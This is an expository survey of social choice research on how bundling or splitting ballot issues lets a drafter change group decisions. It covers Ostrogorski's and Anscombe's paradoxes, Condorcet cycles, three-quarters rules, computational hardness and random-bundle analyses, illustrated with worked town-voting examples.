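# Bundling and splitting issues on a ballot: how the drafter's choices change the outcome

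## Issues, ballot items and the people who draft them

Bundling means combining two or more separate questions into one proposal that voters must accept or reject as a whole. Splitting means dividing a proposal and holding a vote on each part. Either can change what a group decides even if no member's opinions change, so the person who drafts the questions has some influence over the outcome. Economists, political scientists and computer scientists study that influence within social choice theory, the study of how groups turn individual opinions into joint decisions.

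Many votes bundle several issues into one choice. Legislatures combine dozens of measures into a single omnibus bill, governments put a package of reforms to voters as one referendum question, and a voter who backs a party for its tax plans has to accept its foreign policy as well. *It Is Easy For Multi-Issue Bundles To Advance Anti-Democratic Agendas* (Jones, Chervenak and Christakis, 2023) gives the everyday example of friends who are too hungry to vote on pizza toppings one by one, so they choose between a pizza with everything and a plain one.

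### The parts of the model

An *issue* is a yes-or-no question on which voters have an opinion, such as whether the town should build a library. An *item* is one line on the ballot, on which the group takes a single yes-or-no vote. An item often contains exactly one issue, but it may contain several or only part of one. An item with two or more issues is a *bundle*, and its issues pass or fail together.

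The *drafter* is whoever decides how to sort the issues into items. Other names in the literature are agenda setter, chair and proposer. In a committee, the drafter is usually the person running the meeting. On American state ballots, it may be the citizens who write an initiative or the legislators who refer a measure to the voters. *Agenda Setting by Direct Democracy* (Damore, Bowler and Nicholson 2021) compares these two routes.

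If an item fails, the *status quo* stays in place. For convenience, we give the status quo a value of zero for every voter and measure the passing of each issue as a gain or loss. The size of that gain or loss is the voter's *stake*. Jones and colleagues give every voter the same stake in every issue. *Condorcet Winners and Anscombe's Paradox Under Weighted Binary Voting* (Baharav, Constantinescu and Wattenhofer, 2025) lets some issues weigh more than others, and distinguishes between voters sharing one set of weights and each voter having their own.

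Preferences are *separable* when a voter's opinion on each issue does not depend on what happens to the other issues. Someone who wants more police officers only if the town also raises the tax to pay for them does not have separable preferences. Most models of bundling make the stronger assumption that preferences are separable and a voter's gain from several issues is the sum of the gains from each. *Slicing and Bundling* (Câmara and Eguia, 2017) bases its theory of legislative drafting on this stronger assumption.

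Let v(i, j) be voter i's gain if issue j passes. The voter's gain from a ballot item is the sum of v(i, j) over all the issues in it. A voter who votes *sincerely* says yes exactly when they prefer that the item pass rather than fail, which here means when the sum is above zero.

We can expect voters to vote sincerely on each item as long as they do not trade votes or have to ration a fixed stock of them. Under majority rule, a single vote matters only when it decides the result, and then a yes vote passes the item and a no vote defeats it. Nothing that happens on one item affects what a voter wants from the next, so a voter gains nothing by opposing an item they like. Câmara and Eguia reach the same conclusion for bills taken in sequence by reasoning backwards. On the last bill, legislators vote for what they prefer, whatever happened before. Because they know this, they have no reason to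 vote against their preferences on the bill before it, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier bill.

Two benchmarks help in judging a result. The *issue-by-issue majority* is the set of decisions a group makes when it holds a separate majority vote on each issue. A *Condorcet winner* is a set of decisions that no other set would beat in a direct majority vote. If every voter has some stake in every issue and preferences are separable, only the issue-by-issue majority can be a Condorcet winner, apart from exact ties. Any other set goes against the majority on at least one issue, so it loses to the same set with that decision changed to the majority's choice. But the issue-by-issue majority may also lose to another set, and then there is no Condorcet winner.

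### Three voters and two issues

Suppose a town is considering a library (issue X) and a sports hall (issue Y). Voter A lives next to the site of the library and would gain 3 from it after paying A's share of the tax. A lives too far from the sports hall to use it and would lose c on it. Voter B would gain 3 from the sports hall and lose c on the library. Voter C lives far from both and would lose c on each. The last column of the table shows each voter's gain if the two issues form one item.

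| | Library (X) | Sports hall (Y) | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +3 | −c | 3 − c |
| B | −c | +3 | 3 − c |
| C | −c | −c | −2c |
| Total | 3 − 2c | 3 − 2c | 6 − 4c |

In separate votes, both projects fail by 1 to 2, because only A wants the library and only B wants the sports hall. As a bundle, they pass by 2 to 1 whenever c is below 3, because A accepts the sports hall to get the library and B accepts the library to get the sports hall. C, who wants neither, is outvoted. With c = 2, the payoffs match those of two policies in Câmara and Eguia's opening example, where the drafter is a legislator with an education bill and a gun control bill that would each fail alone. They remark that bundling works much like vote trading, in which A and B would promise to support each other's project.

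The vote does not show whether the bundle is good for the town, which depends on c. The bundle adds 2 to the voters' total gain at c = 1 and subtracts 2 at c = 2, but it passes 2 to 1 in both cases because a majority vote counts how many people gain, not how much. For any c between 1.5 and 3, the bundle passes and leaves the three voters worse off in total.

These totals make sense only if one person's gain can be compared with another's, as it could if all gains were sums of money. Baharav and colleagues avoid this comparison, since each voter's weights add up to one and show only what matters most to that voter. Jones and colleagues do compare gains between voters. They score each outcome by the group's total gain and also by the number of issues on which the result matches the issue-by-issue majority. The two scores can disagree. In the town example with c = 1, the bundle raises the total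 gain but goes against the majority on both issues.

At c = 3 the stakes are equal, and A and B do not care whether the bundle passes. The result then depends on what authors assume indifferent voters do, which they tend to settle in a footnote. Câmara and Eguia assume they vote yes, which would pass the bundle by 2 to 1, while Baharav and colleagues assume they abstain, which would defeat it by 1 to 0. With only two issues, the example therefore needs unequal stakes for its result not to depend on this assumption, though a well-known case with five voters and three issues works with equal stakes.

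With every sign flipped, A loses 3 from X and gains c from Y, B gains c from X and loses 3 from Y, and C gains c from each. Both issues pass alone by 2 to 1. The bundle fails by 1 to 2 if c is below 3, because A and B each have one large loss that outweighs a small gain. A drafter can thus stop two popular measures by joining them. The totals flip too, so when the bundle fails, the voters avoid a combined loss of 2 at c = 1 but miss a combined gain of 2 at c = 2.

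The same pattern appears if the town already has the library and the sports hall and votes on closing them. Closing the library leaves A worse off by 3 but saves B and C their taxes, so it passes on its own, as does closing the sports hall. A proposal to close both fails. Separate votes therefore leave the town with neither building and a bundled vote leaves it with both, whether or not it had them to begin with. Bundling removes the option of having only one building, so voters must choose between both and neither, and A and B each prefer both.

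### Other powers that share the name "agenda setting"

Grouping issues is only one of the things that people mean by agenda setting, and the literature on the others is larger.

In communication research, the phrase refers to influence over which questions the public thinks about. McCombs and Shaw (1972), in *The agenda-setting function of mass media*, argued that readers judge an issue's importance partly from how much space a newspaper gives it and where it appears. Empirical work on the idea began in the United States in 1968 and later spread to other countries (Weaver, McCombs and Shaw, 2004, *Agenda-Setting Research*). In the model, news coverage affects how voters perceive the stakes. If reports about the sports hall persuade A that it will cost A 4 rather than 1, A turns against the bundle and it fails. A drafter who groups issues changes the result without persuading any voters.

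Control over the order of votes is a separate power, but it has no effect when preferences are separable and each item is decided on its own. Voters then give the same answers in any order, as Alon, Falik and colleagues (2013) point out in *Bundling Attacks in Judgment Aggregation*. Order matters when the group compares whole packages and the winner of each round faces the next proposal, as happens with amendments in many legislatures.

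The three voters in the original example, with c below 3, show that the order of the votes can change the result. The town starts with nothing, and the two proposals are "both" and "library only". If "both" comes first, it beats "nothing" with the votes of A and B. "Library only" then beats "both" with the votes of A and C, neither of whom wants the sports hall, so the town gets just a library. In the other order, "library only" loses to "nothing", then "both" wins, and the town gets two buildings. Voters who looked ahead would vote differently in the first round, but the order would still matter. They would end up with nothing in the first sequence and the library in the second. Order matters here because the majority preferences form a cycle in which "nothing" beats "library only", "library only" beats "both", and "both" beats "nothing", so there is no Condorcet winner.

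*Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) shows how far a chair can exploit such cycles. In its example, the chair ranks four policies w, x, y, z, from best to worst, and the group starts at z. With three voters, the rankings might be z, w, x, y for the first, x, y, z, w for the second and y, z, w, x for the third. Majorities then prefer y to z, x to y, and w to x. If the chair proposes y, then x, then w, the group moves from z to w, although all three voters prefer z to w.

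That route assumes short-sighted voters, and Ali and colleagues credit it to the political scientist Richard McKelvey, who described it in 1976. Voters with foresight can limit the chair to x if the chair must announce the whole sequence in advance. If the chair can pick each proposal after seeing the last result, foresight no longer helps them. In the first of three rounds, the voters know that accepting y will lead to w, and that rejecting it will leave two rounds in which the chair can move them from z to x. Two of the three prefer w to x, so they accept y. The general idea has some support from real committees. Plott and Levine took up the subject when their large flying club was about to vote on its fleet of aircraft. In *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (1978), they concluded that within some range of circumstances, control of the agenda alone appears to be enough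 to control the decision.

*Gatekeeping* is control over which proposals reach a vote. Shor and Kistner, in *Comparing Leviathans*, measure it across American state legislatures from 2011 to 2023, where the majority party is usually suspected of deciding what reaches the floor. On yes-or-no issues, this power can only protect the status quo, as when a gatekeeper keeps a popular measure off the ballot. Gatekeeping can't get the library past A, B and C as a separate item, but bundling it with other items will.

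A gatekeeper has more influence when voters are deciding on an amount and no one else may propose one. In *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, Romer and Rosenthal (1978) studied officials who want the largest possible budget and can offer voters a single take-it-or-leave-it figure. These officials can get a larger budget when the fallback, the budget that applies if voters reject the proposal, is further below what the deciding voter wants. Suppose that voter would like to spend 100 and minds overshooting as much as falling short. If the fallback is 80, the voter will accept a budget as high as 120. If it is 40, the officials can get nearly 160. Romer and Rosenthal suggested testing this in Oregon's school districts, where a statutory formula set the fallback and the officials proposing the budget could not change it. The formula took a figure related to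 each district's spending in 1916 and increased it by 6 per cent a year.

Gatekeepers may also hold back an issue that they would win. Barberà and Gerber (2021), in *Deciding on what to Decide*, model a body in which several members can add issues to the agenda and any issue that nobody adds stays undecided. A member who raises a favourable issue may prompt a rival to raise an unfavourable one, so the member may do better by raising nothing. They suggest that this may be one of many reasons why constitutions vary so much in how many topics they cover. One comparative survey lists 70 major topics, of which New Zealand's constitution addresses 21 per cent and Zimbabwe's 81 per cent.

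In practice, the same person often holds several of these powers. Câmara and Eguia's proposer, for example, can leave policies out as well as combine them. To isolate the effect of grouping, Alon and colleagues study a chair who must place every issue in exactly one item. Voters' opinions are fixed, and the order of items doesn't matter to them, so the chair can choose only how to partition the issues into items. There are two ways to partition two issues (together or apart), five ways to partition three, and 115,975 ways to partition ten.

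## How a package can pass when every part would fail

In the town with three voters, the bundle passed because A and B each cared more about one building than the other. When all stakes are equal, a package can still pass even though a majority opposes each part, but only if it covers at least three issues. Suppose the town has five voters and adds a park to its list. Voters 1, 2 and 3 each want a different pair of projects, and voters 4 and 5 want none. Everyone gains 1 from each project they want and loses 1 from each project they don't.

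| Voter | Library | Sports hall | Park | All three together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | +1 |
| 2 | +1 | −1 | +1 | +1 |
| 3 | −1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| 4 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −3 |
| 5 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −3 |
| Votes for and against | 2–3 | 2–3 | 2–3 | 3–2 |
| Total gain | −1 | −1 | −1 | −3 |

Each project fails 2 to 3 on its own, but the bundle passes 3 to 2. Nobody is indifferent, so the result doesn't depend on how indifferent people vote. Separately, the projects get six yes votes and nine no votes in total. Voters 4 and 5 oppose all three projects, so they cast six of those no votes, but they can cast only two against the bundle. The other three voters each oppose one project, but they vote for the bundle because their gains from the other two outweigh that objection.

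With equal stakes, a project raises the total gain exactly when more people want it than oppose it. Deciding each issue by majority vote therefore always produces the highest total, and any package that departs from those results produces a lower one. In the three-voter town, by contrast, the bundle raised the total whenever c was below 1.5.

Baharav and colleagues open their paper with this table, with every sign reversed. In their version, each issue passes 3 to 2, but a proposal to pass all three fails 2 to 3.

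### Ostrogorski's paradox and Anscombe's paradox

Two paradoxes describe this kind of conflict, and writers often use the same five-voter table for both.

The political scientists Douglas Rae and Hans Daudt described Ostrogorski's paradox in 1976. It is named after Moisei Ostrogorski, who wrote about party organisation. In its original form, two parties take opposite positions on every issue, and each voter backs the party they agree with on more issues. The paradox occurs when the winning party holds the minority position on most issues. *The Common Structure of Paradoxes in Aggregation Theory* (Grandi, 2014) mentions a stronger version, in which a majority agrees with the losing party on every issue. The five voters produce this stronger version if one party promises all three projects and the other promises none.

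Anscombe's paradox, which the philosopher G. E. M. Anscombe also published in 1976, does not involve parties. It occurs when a group votes on each issue separately and more than half of the voters each disagree with more than half of the decisions. In the town, separate votes reject all three projects, and voters 1, 2 and 3 each lose on two of them.

Nurmi (1998), in *Voting paradoxes and referenda*, gives an example of Anscombe's paradox without Ostrogorski's. Voter 1 wants the first and second of three issues, voter 2 wants none, voter 3 wants the second and third, and voters 4 and 5 want the first and third. Separate votes pass the first and third issues and reject the second. Voters 1, 2 and 3 are a majority, and each disagrees with two of the three decisions, so this is Anscombe's paradox. If a party that favours all three issues runs against a party that favours none, it wins four of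 the five votes. A majority also agrees with it on two of the three issues, so there is no Ostrogorski paradox. Anscombe's own example shows both paradoxes, which may be one reason people confuse them.

Newer work defines both paradoxes by comparing sets of decisions. Baharav and colleagues say Ostrogorski's paradox occurs when some set of decisions beats the issue-by-issue majority in a direct vote, and Anscombe's occurs when the exact opposite set beats it. Laffond and Lainé (2009) define Ostrogorski's paradox the same way. Under these definitions, every case of Anscombe's paradox is also a case of Ostrogorski's. The relationship is nearly the reverse under the older definitions, where the strong form of Ostrogorski's paradox is a special case of Anscombe's. From here on, both names have their newer meaning.

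Adding two projects that all five voters want, such as road repairs and street lights, produces Ostrogorski's paradox without Anscombe's. The issue-by-issue majority now builds those two and rejects the other three. Every voter prefers this result to its exact opposite, since even voters 1, 2 and 3 agree with the opposite on only two of the five issues. Yet "build all five" beats the issue-by-issue majority by 3 to 2. Both sets include the road repairs and the lights, so these cancel out and leave the same choice as before. For this reason, Ostrogorski's paradox occurs exactly when Anscombe's occurs on some subset of the issues, provided all voters give the issues the same weights.

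### Why such a package reveals a cycle

With separable preferences, only the set of decisions that a majority prefers on each issue can be a Condorcet winner, because any other set loses to a version of itself with one decision flipped. This holds even if stakes are unequal or a voter's total gain isn't the sum of their gains on each issue.

Only the issue-by-issue majority could beat every other package, so if some package beats it, no package beats all the others. In *Computing the Best Policy That Survives a Vote*, Constantinescu and Wattenhofer (2023) therefore describe Ostrogorski's paradox as equivalent, in this setting, to the Condorcet paradox, in which majority preferences form a cycle.

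If the town approves all three projects and then votes on dropping them one at a time, majority votes lead it in a circle back to building nothing. "All three" beats "nothing" by 3 to 2. "Library and sports hall" then beats "all three", because three voters don't want the park. "Library only" beats "library and sports hall", and "nothing" beats "library only", each time by 3 to 2.

The result comes from Kadane's *On division of the question* (1972), which credits James Crook and Charles Goetz with conjecturing part of it. Kadane proved that if one set of decisions beats all others, it is the issue-by-issue majority. If no set does, there is a cycle whose members beat every set outside it, and the issue-by-issue majority is in that cycle. He did not think this second part very satisfactory, since the cycle may contain every possible set. In the town, it contains all eight, so a chain of majority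 votes can lead from any set to any other.

Schwartz (1977), in *Collective Choice, Separation of Issues and Vote Trading*, extended the first part to a more abstract model, where the group that can impose a decision need not be a simple majority. If no such group prefers any alternative to a particular outcome, separate votes must select that outcome as long as members don't trade votes. Vote trading can lead to a very different outcome.

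Kadane also proposed a procedural way out of the cycle, based on a common parliamentary rule called division of the question, under which a motion on several subjects must be split if a member asks. If the chair applies the rule automatically to every amendment, members can change only one decision at a time, and the issue-by-issue majority is the only set of decisions that survives every amendment. The rule prevents votes on the joint changes that could defeat that set.

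Kadane listed nine American states that put constitutional revisions to their voters between 1967 and 1969. Five states each submitted a single package, and all five packages failed. The other four divided their revisions into 37 questions, of which 35 passed. He suggests that most voters liked reform in general but that a few strongly disliked each provision, so a package united the opponents of different provisions. This reverses the three-voter example, since the package fails even though each part would pass alone. The results fit his explanation but don't confirm it, because voters in the five states never voted on the parts separately, and those packages may have been more controversial to begin with.

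### When the parts and the whole cannot conflict

Wagner (1983), in *Anscombe's paradox and the rule of three-fourths*, showed that Anscombe's paradox cannot occur if the winning side averages at least three-quarters of the voters across the issues.

The proof counts voters' agreements with the decisions in two ways, voter by voter and issue by issue. Suppose more than half of the voters each disagree with more than half of the decisions. Each of these voters agrees with less than half of the decisions, and each of the others agrees with at most all of them, so the average voter agrees with less than three-quarters. Counted issue by issue, the same agreements give the average size of the winning side, which must therefore also be less than three-quarters of the voters.

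Wagner generalised the rule in *Avoiding Anscombe's paradox* (1984). If the winning sides average at least 1 − αβ of the voters, then no more than a share β of the voters can disagree with more than a share α of the decisions. Setting both α and β to one half gives the three-quarters rule. If the winning sides average five-sixths of the voters, no more than a third of the voters can be on the losing side of most issues.

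A high average majority across the issues does not rule out Ostrogorski's paradox, because a few near-unanimous issues can raise the average even when others are close. With the road repairs and street lights on the list, the winning sides in the town average 76 per cent, yet "build all five" still beats the issue-by-issue majority. Baharav and colleagues show that a majority of three-quarters on every issue does rule it out, if all voters weight the issues in the same way. Majorities that large are hard to achieve. Nurmi thinks that such thresholds are useful mainly as a reason to look for other ways of avoiding the paradoxes.

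The *single-switch* condition holds if the issues can be put in a line so that every voter approves an unbroken run starting from one end. We may first reword any issue as its opposite, so that a yes becomes a no. For example, the line might run from cycle lanes and bus subsidies to a car park and a wider road. Some voters approve the first one or two, others approve the last one or two, and nobody approves only the middle two. If the condition holds and voters share the same weights, the issue-by-issue majority is always a Condorcet winner, however close the votes are.

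Laffond and Lainé introduced the condition in 2006 for issues of equal weight. Baharav and colleagues extended it to unequal weights that all voters share. They also found a quick test for it, which takes time proportional to the number of voters times the number of issues. When the condition fails, the opinions of either three voters on four issues or four voters on three issues are always enough to prove it. In the town, the opinions of voters 1 to 4 are enough.

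A table with many rows and columns of random yeses and noes almost never meets the condition. Real opinions are not random, and a strong left–right divide would make the condition more likely to hold, but a single voter with an unusual combination of views can make it fail. The condition then no longer rules out the paradox, though the paradox may still not occur.

### Checking for a Condorcet winner

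Outside these safe cases, checking whether the issue-by-issue majority is a Condorcet winner may require comparing it with every other set of decisions. There are 1,023 others with ten issues and more than a billion with thirty. Baharav and colleagues prove that the problem is co-NP-hard, even with equal weights and an odd number of voters. Therefore, no method can be fast on all large cases unless P = NP, that is, unless every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve.

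The proof starts from a problem already known to be hard, which is deciding whether there is a set of issues that all n voters prefer to passing every issue. It assumes that each issue has at least one supporter, since the other case is easy. It then adds n − 1 voters who want every issue to pass. Passing everything becomes the issue-by-issue majority outcome, and another set can beat it only if all n original voters prefer that set. Anyone who could quickly find a set that wins a majority could therefore also solve the original problem.

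Baharav and colleagues take some comfort that an opponent of the issue-by-issue majority may be unable to find the package that would defeat it. But the theorem concerns the worst cases among long lists of issues, and a computer can check every package on a list of ten almost instantly. A drafter who knows the voters' opinions can exploit the paradox deliberately.

If there is no Condorcet winner, a group might settle for a weaker kind of approval. A voter *supports* a set of decisions if they agree with it on issues carrying more than half of the total weight, that is, if they prefer it to its exact opposite. A set is *majority-supported* if at least as many voters support it as oppose it. Baharav and colleagues show that when all voters give the issues the same weights, there is always a majority-supported set that agrees with the issue-by-issue majority on more than half of the total weight.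 The proof shows that, in a suitably weighted average over all sets with that level of agreement, supporters are at least as numerous as opponents, so at least one of these sets must be majority-supported.

In the town, two voters support building nothing and three oppose it. Four support building only the library and one opposes it, and this option matches the issue-by-issue majority on two of the three projects. But this support means only that four voters prefer building only the library to its opposite, building the sports hall and the park. In a direct vote, building only the library loses to building nothing by 2 to 3.

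### When voters weigh issues differently

Voters often disagree about how important each issue is, though the conditions and guarantees so far have assumed that they agree. Drutman's *The Paradoxical Reason Republicans Win Elections Despite Unpopular Policies* sorts American voters by their positions on four issues. Among those who sided with the Democrats on three of the four, Biden led Trump by 54.2 to 21 per cent. Among those who sided with the Republicans on three, Trump led by 70.2 to 4.4. If voters counted issues and cared about nothing else, both groups would have voted solidly for the party they agreed with more often. Some of the gap may come from things other than the four issues, such as the candidates, but counting issues clearly describes these voters poorly.

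Baharav and colleagues let each voter divide a total weight of 1 among the issues as they choose. The majority on an issue is then the side whose voters place more total weight on it, rather than the side with more voters. A small group that cares a lot about an issue can therefore outweigh a larger group that cares less.

Suppose two voters want the library and give it a weight of 0.9 each, while three oppose it and give it 0.55 each. All five want road repairs and put the rest of their weight on them. The library has a weight of 1.8 for it and 1.65 against, so the weighted majority favours building it even though three of the five voters are opposed. Those three care more about the library than about the roads, so they reject any set that includes it. Every set that most voters support therefore contradicts the weighted majority on the library, which carries 69 per cent of the average voter's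 weight. With more voters and more lopsided weights, Baharav and colleagues bring that figure as close to 100 per cent as they like. If every voter counts equally on each issue, the conflict disappears. The library fails by 2 to 3, the road repairs pass unanimously, and that combination is a Condorcet winner.

Another of the paper's examples has 19 voters and three issues. Fifteen of the voters form three groups of five. Each group strongly opposes a different issue, giving it three-fifths of their total weight, and mildly favours the other two. The last four voters favour all three issues and weigh them equally. Each issue therefore has a majority of 14 to 5 when voters are counted equally, and a narrow majority when they are counted by weight. But any package that passes two or more issues is opposed by at least two of the groups, which is at least ten of the 19 voters. A package with majority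 support can therefore match the majority on at most one of the three issues, so agreement on more than half the issues can't be guaranteed under either way of counting.

The other results change as follows:

- The theorem about Condorcet winners still holds if majorities count heads and every voter has some stake in every issue. It fails if majorities count weight, as the library and the road repairs show.
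- The single-switch condition stops giving protection under either definition. Any table with only two issues meets it, including the three-voter town, where the bundle nevertheless beats the issue-by-issue majority.
- The three-quarters rule still excludes Anscombe's paradox if majorities count weight, but not if they count heads. Extending the 19-voter example to five issues gives 51 voters, of whom 42 favour each issue, or 82 per cent. Even so, 45 of the 51 would rather reject all five issues than pass them all, because each of the 45 has one objection that outweighs four mild gains. By weight, the majority on each issue is only about 51 per cent.

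### Which majority has the better claim

When the two majorities conflict, both sides can claim to speak for most voters. Nurmi concludes that such paradoxes make the will of the people fundamentally ambiguous. In *Which Majority Should Rule?*, Wodak raises a similar question about elections in which the party with the most votes wins fewer seats. He finds that political philosophers have paid this question little attention.

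The argument for judging the decisions as a whole is that people have to live with all of them together. If most people would prefer a different set, it is hard to say that the majority got what it wanted. Baharav and colleagues also worry that an opponent could call a final vote between the two sets and reveal widespread dissatisfaction with a democratically reached outcome. Kadane gives an extreme case in which three voters decide three issues, each of which takes a dollar from a different voter and gives thirty cents to each of the other two. All three issues pass by 2 to 1, and every voter ends up forty cents poorer. The voters would unanimously support a proposal to reject all three, and none of them would have reason to ask for it to be split.

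Defenders of issue-by-issue voting can reply that a package has a majority only against a particular alternative. Three voters in the town prefer all three projects to none, but three also prefer just the library and the sports hall to all three. Any package that departs from the issue-by-issue majority can be beaten by dropping or restoring a single part. The issue-by-issue majority itself can lose only to a package that changes several decisions at once. Hugh Ward and Albert Weale defend issue-by-issue voting under the name "majorities rule". According to Ropponen, they argue that it responds closely to what the public wants and is immune to strategic voting.

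Counting majorities can't settle whether to vote on the package or its parts. In a cycle, every set of decisions loses to some other set, so the majority that supports the package has no better claim than the majority that would amend it. The size of the voters' stakes is a better basis for choosing. If all stakes are equal, the case for separate votes is stronger, because deciding each issue by majority gives the highest total gain, so no other set of decisions can be better for everyone. Kadane's three voters have unequal stakes, and in their case the argument for the package is very strong.

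Issue-by-issue voting also does not settle who decides what the issues are. Ropponen objects that it worsens the agenda problem, since the choice of what to put on the ballot affects the result and may leave some voters without the option they prefer.

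## How much a drafter can change by bundling

Suppose a drafter has a fixed list of issues, knows what every voter thinks of each one, must put each issue into exactly one item, and wants as many of the decisions as possible to go a particular way. In the town with five voters, a drafter who wants all three projects can get them by putting them in a single item, although a majority opposes each. Few drafters will face such favorable opinions, so it matters how often some grouping works and how much of the list the drafter can win with it.

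Alon and colleagues assume that their chair wants every issue to pass. This also covers a chair who wants some issues to fail, because the chair can reword any issue as its opposite. They also assume that every issue matters equally to a voter, so a voter backs a bundle if they support at least half the issues in it. A bundle can then pass only if at least a quarter of all the voters' opinions on its issues are favourable, which follows from the same kind of counting as Wagner's three-quarters rule. A chair with less support than that can't pass the whole list, however the issues are grouped. In the five-voter town, 40 per cent of opinions are favourable, and a single bundle is enough to pass the whole list.

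### Finding the right grouping

Alon and colleagues prove that two versions of the chair's problem are NP-hard, so no method can solve every large case quickly unless P = NP.

In one version, the chair wants to know whether any bundle of a given size would pass. The proof starts from a known problem in which a lobbyist can buy a limited number of voters and wants to win at least half of the issues. If the opinions are listed in a table with a row for each voter and a column for each issue, swapping the rows and columns turns the choice of which voters to buy into the choice of which issues to leave out of the bundle. A fast method for the chair's problem would therefore also solve the lobbyist's.

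In the other version, the chair wants to know whether any grouping passes the whole list. This proof starts from a puzzle equivalent to seating guests at three tables so that the members of each listed trio all sit at different tables. Each guest becomes an issue, and each trio becomes five voters, two of whom support all three of the trio's issues while the other three support one each. Alon and colleagues then add issues that all these voters support and more voters who oppose everything. They choose the numbers so that the chair can pass the whole list only with three bundles that each contain one member of every trio. A chair who could always find a winning grouping quickly could therefore also solve the seating puzzle quickly.

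*How to Put Through Your Agenda in Collective Binary Decisions* (Alon, Bredereck and colleagues, 2013) studies a leader who needs only one package to pass and may leave other issues out. Voters accept a package only if they support more than half of the proposals in it. In one example, four voters consider five proposals, and the leader wants the fourth and fifth, which have two supporters each and so lack a majority on their own. If the leader adds the first proposal, which voters 1, 2 and 3 support, those three voters each support two of the three proposals and accept the package. Finding such a package is hard in general but manageable when there are few issues or few voters.

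That exception covers most committees. A computer can try every grouping of ten issues, so the hardness results would protect voters only when the drafter has many issues to group and many people to persuade.

### A threshold at one half

The hardness proofs use specially constructed opinions. To study more typical cases, Alon and colleagues draw the opinions at random. Each voter agrees with the chair on each issue with probability p, independently of all other opinions.

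If each voter agrees with the chair on each issue with probability p, and p is above one half, the chair can put everything in one bundle. When p is 0.55, a voter will support most of 11 issues with probability 0.63, and most of 101 with probability 0.84. With enough voters or enough issues, the bundle is almost certain to pass. But with many voters, most issues would also pass alone, so bundling adds little.

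If p is below one half, large bundles hurt the chair. At p = 0.45, a voter supports most of 11 issues with probability 0.37, so the chair does better putting each issue to a separate vote, though a large electorate will still almost certainly reject it. The chair could also search the many possible bundles for one that happens to have unusually high support. Alon and colleagues show that when the number of voters is much larger than the logarithm of the number of issues, the chance that the chair can pass even one issue this way falls towards zero.

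At exactly one half, separate votes give the chair about half of the issues. Bundling can nearly always deliver the rest if the list is long enough, and Alon and colleagues give a fast method for doing it:

1. Pick out the issues whose support falls slightly short of half, by between half and one standard deviation. With 10,000 voters, these are the issues with 4,950 to 4,975 supporters, and they make up about 15 per cent of the list.
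2. Sort these weak issues into bundles of three. Most of the bundles fail, but a small share pass because enough voters happen to like two of the three issues. The proof relies on a share of just over 0.5 per cent.
3. Put everything else into one large bundle, including the threes that failed.

The method works because the bundles of three that pass take some weak issues out of the large bundle, leaving issues whose average support is slightly above one half. With n voters and z issues in the large bundle, its expected lead grows in proportion to √(nz), while the random variation in the vote grows only with √n. As the list gets longer, the lead becomes large compared with the variation, so the large bundle almost always passes.

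The successful groups of three used in the proof contain only about one issue in a thousand, so the large bundle's advantage is tiny and the guarantee applies only to extremely long lists. It is of little use for a ballot with ten questions.

The claim that the chair can win nothing when p is below one half depends on how ties are counted. Alon and colleagues count a voter who likes exactly half of a bundle as a yes, so a voter rejects a bundle of two only if they dislike both issues. At p = 0.4, the voter accepts it with probability 1 − 0.6², or 0.64, so a chair with many voters and an even number of issues could win everything by pairing the issues. Pairing works whenever p is above 1 − 1/√2, or about 0.29. The claim therefore holds only if tied voters abstain or vote no, or if every bundle has an odd number of issues. The method for p = 1/2 works without counting ties as yes votes, because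 a voter can't be split evenly over three issues and the chair can keep the large bundle odd by taking out an issue that passes alone.

Whether voters' opinions on different projects are independent matters at least as much. Suppose each of the five voters in the town stands for a thousand people with the same opinions. Every project then has 40 per cent support, yet the bundle passes by 3,000 to 2,000 because so much of the opposition is concentrated in the same 2,000 people. If every voter instead supported either all the projects or none, no grouping would change any result. We therefore can't tell how much a chair could win if we know only the average level of support.

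### Two scores and the value of random bundles

Jones and colleagues give each result two scores, both from −1 to 1. For the *utility score*, which measures total gain, they add up every voter's gains and losses from the bundle, reverse the sign if the bundle fails, and divide by the number of voters times the number of issues. The *issue score* is the number of decisions that match the majority on that issue minus the number that don't, divided by the number of issues. When the town's bundle passes, its utility score is −3/15, or −0.2, and its issue score is −1.

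They first ask how a bundle performs if nobody has designed it. When each opinion is a coin flip, and there are n voters and m issues, the expected utility score of a single bundle is approximately

2 / (π√(nm)).

On average, the winning side has about √(2n/π) more voters than the losing side, and the other voters cancel out. Each extra voter is on the winning side because they like more issues than they dislike, or the reverse, by about √(2m/π) on average. Multiplying these two numbers gives the group's total gain, and dividing that gain by nm gives the score.

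The score for one random bundle is positive but very small. With 101 voters and 101 issues, the expected total gain is about 64, compared with about 810 from separate votes and a maximum of 10,201 if everyone got their way on everything. The bundle therefore gives voters only about 8 per cent of what they would gain from separate votes. It performs better when opinion is less evenly divided. If each opinion is favourable with probability p, the score in large groups approaches |2p − 1|, because the bundle and the separate votes then nearly always produce the same results.

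Dividing the issues at random into k bundles multiplies the expected score by about √k, so four bundles score about twice as high as one, and 16 score about four times as high. The approximation fails when the bundles become very small, but it suggests that a group too busy to vote on every issue can gain a lot from a few extra votes if nobody manipulates the grouping.

In individual cases, splitting a bundle can still reverse the decision on every issue. When Jones and colleagues randomly split random bundles in two, this happened in roughly 3 to 9 per cent of cases, depending on the number of voters and issues. In their example, three vegetarians, three meat-eaters and one person who eats anything reject a pizza with every topping by 6 to 1. If they vote on the meat and the vegetables separately, both pass by 4 to 3.

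### A drafter who opposes every majority

Jones and colleagues then introduce a drafter who has no vote, knows every opinion and wants the minority side to win on every issue.

A drafter can defeat popular measures by bundling them into a package that every voter rejects. In one example, seven voters consider nine issues, and each voter likes four and dislikes five, so all seven vote against the package. Seven of the issues have four supporters each and the other two have none, so those seven would each have passed alone by 4 to 3. The technique resembles gerrymandering, in which politicians draw electoral districts to waste their opponents' votes.

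Sorting issues into bundles by popularity doesn't necessarily produce the results the majority wants. Another example has 13 voters and 21 issues, 11 of which have majority support. If the drafter puts those 11 in one bundle and the other ten in another, the popular bundle fails with only two votes in favour, and the unpopular one passes with ten. All 21 issues are decided against the majority's wishes, even though the grouping looks like an honest attempt to separate good proposals from bad ones.

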